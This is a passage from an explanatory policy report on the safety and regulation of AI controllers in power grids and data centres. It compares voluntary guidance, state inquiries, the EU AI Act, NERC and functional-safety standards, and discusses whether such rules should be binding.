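A safeguard does the most harm when it disconnects equipment at a bad moment for the grid, as the dip counters in Virginia and the relay near Granada did. A halt for AI controllers could do the same. If eight fleets together drawing 300 MW all dropped to zero on the same alarm, the grid would lose 300 MW of demand at once. Applying the AI's ramp limit to the halt as well would spread the drop over 45 seconds. Equipment in immediate danger still has to disconnect at once, but most alarms about an AI's behaviour are less urgent. Ride-through rules for data centres apply the same principle, since they allow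 disconnection only when conditions are bad enough to justify it.

### Assured autonomy and AAIGF-E

Dai, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Assured Autonomy*, combine many of these safeguards in one proposal for AI in power grids, hospitals, transport and supply chains. They argue that AI needs more explicit limits as it gains authority. Their design generates test scenarios that obey physical constraints, then chooses the control policy by its worst case:

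best policy = the one with the lowest value of (highest expected cost under any plausible conditions)

The result depends heavily on the range of conditions treated as plausible. Too narrow a range leaves the policy unprepared for a rare storm, while too wide a range wastes money every day. Dai and colleagues suggest basing the range on past periods of stress and publishing ordinary and worst-case results together, so that managers and regulators can see the trade-off.

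Once the AI is running, monitoring software narrows its permitted actions when a reading passes a hard limit. If breaches continue, a more conservative policy takes over, and if the risk stays high, a person must authorise further commitments. The proposal weighs false alarms and staff workload against missed problems. It also warns that a second AI model is a weak check on the first because the two often share data and blind spots. It adds that simulated copies are useful for safety only if they generate rare and extreme events.

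Dai and colleagues acknowledge that much of their proposal would hold AI to existing practice in power grids. Operators already plan for the loss of important equipment and keep protection and controlled disconnection as fallbacks. The main addition is a systematic search for the conditions under which a particular AI controller would perform worst. The proposal is conceptual, and Dai and colleagues report no trial in live operation, so there are no figures for how many failures it would prevent or how many false alarms it would cause.

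The Adaptive AI Governance Framework for the Electric Sector (AAIGF-E), published in April 2026, concentrates on how a power company manages its AI. Its 111 controls, in 11 domains, are requirements for the organisation rather than devices. According to its author's website, *AI Governance · OT/ICS Security · Critical Infrastructure*, the framework matches these controls to NERC's security standards and four other sets of guidance. A second paper, published in May, compared the controls with the text of NERC's standards to look for gaps in the standards. No power company appears to have reported using AAIGF-E in service. A trial could start small, for example by deliberately cutting a battery fleet's connection and checking that its allowance expires.

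## What do regulators and standards require of AI in critical infrastructure?

Most rules relevant to AI in power grids and data centres are voluntary, deal only with security, or do not apply yet. Hardly any require testing how automated systems behave together. The clearest exception is a North American standard for automatic emergency schemes on the grid, which was not written for AI and would cover few AI tools. In autumn 2026, officials in New York and Connecticut were still asking utilities which AI systems they used.

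### Voluntary guidance on operational technology

In December 2025, CISA, ASD's ACSC and their partners issued guidance for owners and operators of operational technology (OT). Its four principles are to understand AI, consider whether it suits the task, set up governance and testing, and build in oversight and fallbacks. Under the second principle, owners should first ask whether a tool they already have would do the job.

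An owner who follows the guidance would try an AI system on test equipment first, then on a realistic copy of the live system with real control hardware, and only then on the live system. Once the AI system is running, the owner would log its inputs and outputs under an identity separate from those of people and other machines. These logs would make it easier to spot a conflict between two AI agents.

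The agencies want every AI-enabled process to be able to revert to conventional automation or manual control. Owners should decide in advance how bad the AI's output must be before that happens. They should also press suppliers to disclose any AI in their products, to warn customers when it may give improper advice, and to let operators turn it off. The advice to keep a fallback is harder to follow in a data centre that has given up its buffer of cold coolant.

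The agencies write that "humans are responsible for functional safety", meaning the physical safety of people and equipment. They advise against letting AI actively control systems without a human in the loop. Where AI changes control logic, they suggest safety thresholds, a second sensor or points at which a person has to step in. They warn against using language models to make safety decisions, but an agent that moves computing jobs between data centres to save money could also overload a line, even though its decision is commercial.

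The agencies list cascading failure among the possible effects of unreliable AI, and attribute it to "tighter coupling of actions", but their remedies mostly deal with one AI system at a time. They recommend interoperability tests and an inventory of the components that depend on each AI system, but no joint test of several AI controllers. The guidance is voluntary, nobody checks whether owners follow it, and owners don't have to report anything.

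### Two states ask what utilities are using

New York's order is legally binding, but it mainly requires utilities to provide information. The state's Public Service Commission approved it on 17 September 2026, and it covers gas, water and electric utilities, according to *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in ‘growing dependency’* (Walton, 2026). Each utility must file a complete inventory of its AI uses and disclose the policies and procedures that govern them. The commission will compare these with accepted governance frameworks, Utility Dive reports. Utilities do not have to get permission to use an AI system or prove that it works.

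WXXI News' *New York to begin monitoring utilities' use of AI* reports that utilities had to make their first filings within 60 days and must then report twice a year. The deadline was 16 November if counted from the vote. National Grid, one of the utilities, said it would provide the inventory. The press seems not to have covered the filings by early December.

The inventories may be hard to compare. The order defines AI as a machine-based system that makes "predictions, recommendations, or decisions" towards goals that people set. CISA and its partners use nearly the same definition and count even fixed logic in industrial controllers as AI. One utility could therefore list hundreds of ordinary controllers while another listed only its machine learning tools.

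In October, Connecticut's attorney general, William Tong, and its consumer counsel, Claire Coleman, asked the state's utility regulator to open a similar review. Greenwich Free Press' *AG Tong and Consumer Counsel Coleman Petition PURA for Probe of AI* reports that utilities would have to state each system's objectives and how much human oversight it has. The proposed scope includes grid and power plant operations, forecasting and outside vendors. These details would be more useful than a list of products because they would help show which systems can act alone and which suppliers several utilities share. The petition imposes no requirements unless the regulator acts on it.

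The petition offers little evidence of harm, and both of its examples concern forecasts rather than control of equipment. It cites California wildfires that were ten times bigger than a utility's AI had forecast, and reports that conventional models predicted a north-eastern storm in February better than AI models did. Tong and Coleman did not know whether any utility in the region had relied on AI for that storm.

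The two cases show how little the regulators knew about utilities' use of AI. New York's commission could name a few uses, such as a National Grid system that finds spare capacity for large customers, but wrote that the full extent of AI in utility operations "remains unclear". *Conn. AG, Advocate Want Utility Regulator To Probe AI Use* (Keller, 2026) reports that Connecticut's officials were working partly from public statements by two utility companies, Avangrid and Eversource. This lack of information would slow any investigation of an outage, though it is not evidence that the systems are dangerous.

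The lack of a good inventory also leaves room for suspicion. In November, two Connecticut senators called on utilities to testify in 2027 about their readiness for technology failures. One of them, Bob Duff, said the recent run of national outages looked "coordinated in a way", although there was no evidence of an attack, according to WSHU's *CT legislators want assurances utility companies are prepared for service outages* (2026). With a good inventory, a regulator could at least say which local systems depended on the services that had failed.

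Montana's Right to Compute Act of 2025 requires anyone who deploys AI to control critical infrastructure to write a risk management policy, but lets them write it after the system is in use.

### The EU AI Act and "safety components"

The European Union's AI Act sets much stricter requirements, but only for a narrow group of systems. It treats AI as high-risk when it is a safety component in critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity, according to Addleshaw Goddard's *EU AI Act draft Commission guidelines classification high risk AI systems*. The requirements for these systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law that came into force in July, postponed them to 2 December 2027, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

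Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must manage its risks, document how it works, build in logging and human oversight, and show that it is accurate and robust. For infrastructure, the provider normally assesses its own compliance, and national authorities can investigate later. The company that uses the system must keep its logs for at least six months and assign competent people to oversee it.

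The Act's deadline for reporting a "serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure is two days, compared with 15 for most other serious incidents. It is unclear whether a blackout that ends the same evening would count as irreversible.

Much depends on what counts as a "safety component". The Act's examples include AI that monitors water pressure or controls fire alarms in cloud computing centres. The 2026 amendments tie the term to an intended purpose of preventing or mitigating risks, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, a law firm's summary of the European Commission's draft guidelines, calls the result a narrow gateway because a system has to meet several conditions at once. Software that bids a battery's output into the electricity market would probably not qualify, since its purpose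 is to make money, even though it may control a large amount of power.

A listed system can also avoid the high-risk label if it poses no significant risk of harm, as Jones Day's *Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk* (2026) explains. Adding a human in the loop doesn't by itself remove the label, according to another law firm, Cuatrecasas. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) are not binding, so companies may have to wait for the EU's Court of Justice to settle borderline cases.

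The Act also leaves a gap for older systems. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) reports that a system already in use on 2 December 2027 comes under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A grid company that installs an AI safety system in November 2027 could run it for years without meeting the new requirements. The company would also have a reason to avoid a major redesign, even one that made the system safer.

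The Act covers interaction between systems only in general terms. High-risk AI must be as resilient as possible to errors that arise from its interaction with people or other systems, and the provider must document how it connects to other AI. A provider could meet the resilience requirement by testing its controller against typical equipment, and the Act does not require anyone to test it alongside a competitor's controller on the same line.

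### NERC's security standards

NERC's Critical Infrastructure Protection standards bind the companies that own and operate the high-voltage grid in the United States and much of Canada. Regional bodies audit those companies, and penalties in the United States can exceed $1 million a day for each violation. The standards apply to computing equipment, whether or not it runs AI, if its failure or misuse would affect the grid within 15 minutes.

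That test separates AI tools by speed, so the standards would cover software that switches lines in real time but usually not a tool that makes day-ahead forecasts. They also exclude most local distribution networks and the household batteries connected to them.

Before changing software on the most critical systems, a company must test that the change does not weaken required security controls, but it does not have to test whether the new software makes good decisions. The reporting rules also focus on security. A company must report a cyber incident within an hour of determining that it is reportable, but a bad decision by an AI controller is not a cyber incident if no intruder was involved. If the decision caused a large enough loss of power, another NERC standard would require a report within about a day, whatever the cause.

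A separate NERC standard, on remedial action schemes, comes closest to requiring a joint test. These schemes automatically respond to conditions defined in advance, for instance by disconnecting a power plant when a particular line fails. The organisation that oversees reliability in the area must review each scheme before it goes into service. Grid planners must also evaluate, at least every five years, whether the scheme avoids harmful interactions with other remedial action schemes and with protection and control systems.

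This rule addresses the kind of problem that occurred in Virginia, but it would not have covered the data centres' dip counters, which belonged to customers and were not remedial action schemes. It also might not cover an AI controller that works out its own response to new conditions, because the remedial action scheme category is for responses defined in advance.

### Functional-safety standards

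Functional-safety standards cover equipment that prevents accidents, such as a system that shuts down an overheating boiler. The general one is IEC 61508, and the process industries have their own version, IEC 61511. They bind a company only where a law, regulator or contract requires them, though British safety inspectors treat them as good practice. Before the equipment is used, the company must show that each safety function is reliable enough for its task, and someone independent of the project must assess the evidence.

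For a safety function that rarely has to act, the required reliability comes from a simple calculation:

highest acceptable chance of failure = tolerable accidents per year ÷ dangerous situations per year

Suppose an owner will accept one accident in 10,000 years, and the ordinary controls let a dangerous situation develop once in 20 years. The safety function may fail at most once in every 500 times it is needed, which puts it in the second of the standard's four safety integrity levels. If a new AI controller let such situations develop every two years, the limit would fall to once in 5,000 times, which is the third level. The owner could still use the AI, but would need a more reliable safety function.

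Using AI as the protection itself is much harder to justify. To show with 95% confidence that a system fails less than once in 5,000 times, its developers would need about 15,000 representative trials without a failure, and they would have to know which situations were representative. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 recommends against using AI to correct faults at safety integrity level 2 and above, unless developers can justify an exception. CISA and its partners give similar advice about language models.

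These standards usually treat shutdown as the safe state, so they class an unnecessary shutdown as a safe failure. That makes sense for a boiler, but data centres that together draw thousands of megawatts can endanger the grid by shutting down at the same time. The standards require engineers to consider common-cause failures within a safety system, but not how neighbouring companies' systems would respond to the same voltage dip.

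### British guidance for energy companies

Ofgem, the energy regulator for Great Britain, published guidance on the ethical use of AI in May 2025. Ofgem asks companies to match their precautions to the risk and to keep someone accountable for each use. The guidance is voluntary and adds no approval step, but companies' existing licence conditions and security duties still apply. For example, large electricity companies must report serious disruptions of their network and information systems within 72 hours.

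The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which the British government introduced in November 2025, was drafted to extend such security duties to data centres and to companies that remotely control at least 300 MW of electrical load. A company controlling 60,000 home batteries of 5 kW each would reach that threshold. The bill identifies these companies by how much power they control, whether or not their software uses AI.

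### The instruments compared

| Instrument | Whom it binds | What they must show before use | Who checks | What they must report | Must anyone test several automated systems together? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CISA-led guidance | Nobody | Nothing, though it recommends staged tests | Nobody | Nothing | No |
| New York order | Gas, water and electric utilities | Nothing | Public Service Commission | AI uses and policies, twice a year | No |
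| Connecticut petition | Nobody yet | Nothing | State regulator, if it agrees | AI uses, objectives and oversight, if it agrees | No |
| EU AI Act, from December 2027 | Providers and users of AI safety components | Risk management, accuracy, robustness and human oversight | The provider, then national authorities | Serious disruptions, within two days | No, but systems must be resilient to interaction errors |
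| NERC security standards | High-voltage grid companies | That changes to the most critical systems keep security controls intact | Regional auditors | Cyber incidents, within an hour | No |
| NERC standard on remedial action schemes | Scheme owners and grid planners | That the design passes review | The area's reliability coordinator | An analysis of each operation or failure | Planners must evaluate interactions |
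| Functional-safety standards | Companies whose regulator or contract requires them | That each safety function is reliable enough | An independent assessor | Nothing to a regulator | Only within one safety system or plant |
| Ofgem guidance | Nobody | Nothing | Nobody | Nothing new | No |

### Should the rules be binding?

The industry argues for flexible guidance partly because delay can be expensive. The South Carolina utility Santee Cooper told reporters that an error of one degree in a temperature forecast can change its demand by about 100 MW, and that emergency power can then cost up to $100,000 an hour. It expects a new AI forecasting tool to save millions of dollars a year, Utility Dive reports, though these savings are expected rather than measured. If the tool avoided 20 such hours a year at that price, it would save $2 million, and a rule that delayed it by six months would cost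 customers about $1 million.

Utility Dive cites a Duke University study which found that cutting data centres' peak demand by 1% to 2% could lower electricity rates by 0.5% to 2.8%. Companies are also setting their own limits. Emerald AI, which sells software that adjusts data centres' power use, says that each utility and data centre agree beforehand on the size, notice period, frequency and duration of any reduction. A contract like this can be in place long before a regulator finishes a rule, but it binds only the two parties, and other customers on the same line have no say in it.

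Europe's experience supports the argument that detailed rules can come too early. According to Legal 500, lawmakers postponed the Act's high-risk duties because technical standards were late and some countries had not set up their authorities. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the amendments only postponed the problem. CISA and its partners note that existing AI standards mostly suit office computing. Requiring those standards for grid equipment might add a lot of paperwork without making the equipment much safer.

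Binding rules can also delay repairs. If an operator had to repeat a full assessment before every update, a known fault could go unfixed for months. A legal requirement for human approval would be of little use for a cooling agent that acts within ten seconds.

The best argument for binding rules is that the company deciding how much to spend on safety often bears only a small part of the cost of a failure, as when a data centre disconnects early. Advice is also not always enough. The reclosing sequence in Virginia hardly changed after NERC issued advice in January 2025, and federal regulators have since ordered compulsory standards for computational loads.

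Delay is also a weaker objection to rules for controllers than to rules for AI in general. Santee Cooper's forecasting tool would probably not need approval under any of the instruments in the table. Slate favours wider AI use by utilities but urges care with generative AI in critical decisions close to real time. Regulators can leave forecasts and paperwork lightly regulated while setting firm limits for software that can move a lot of power quickly.

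Such limits can be written without defining AI, as in PJM's draft ride-through rules for data centres. A similar rule for large battery fleets could cap how fast their combined demand changes and specify what the batteries do if they lose contact with their controller. Requiring inventories and incident reports as well would cost little and would help regulators find out whether stricter rules are needed.

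Joint testing is harder because no single company has all the information. Grid planners are the obvious choice, since they already simulate faults and must evaluate interactions between remedial action schemes. They would need working models of each large controller, but suppliers may regard these as trade secrets. A supplier could instead provide sealed software that planners can run but not inspect, though planners would need a new copy after every major update.
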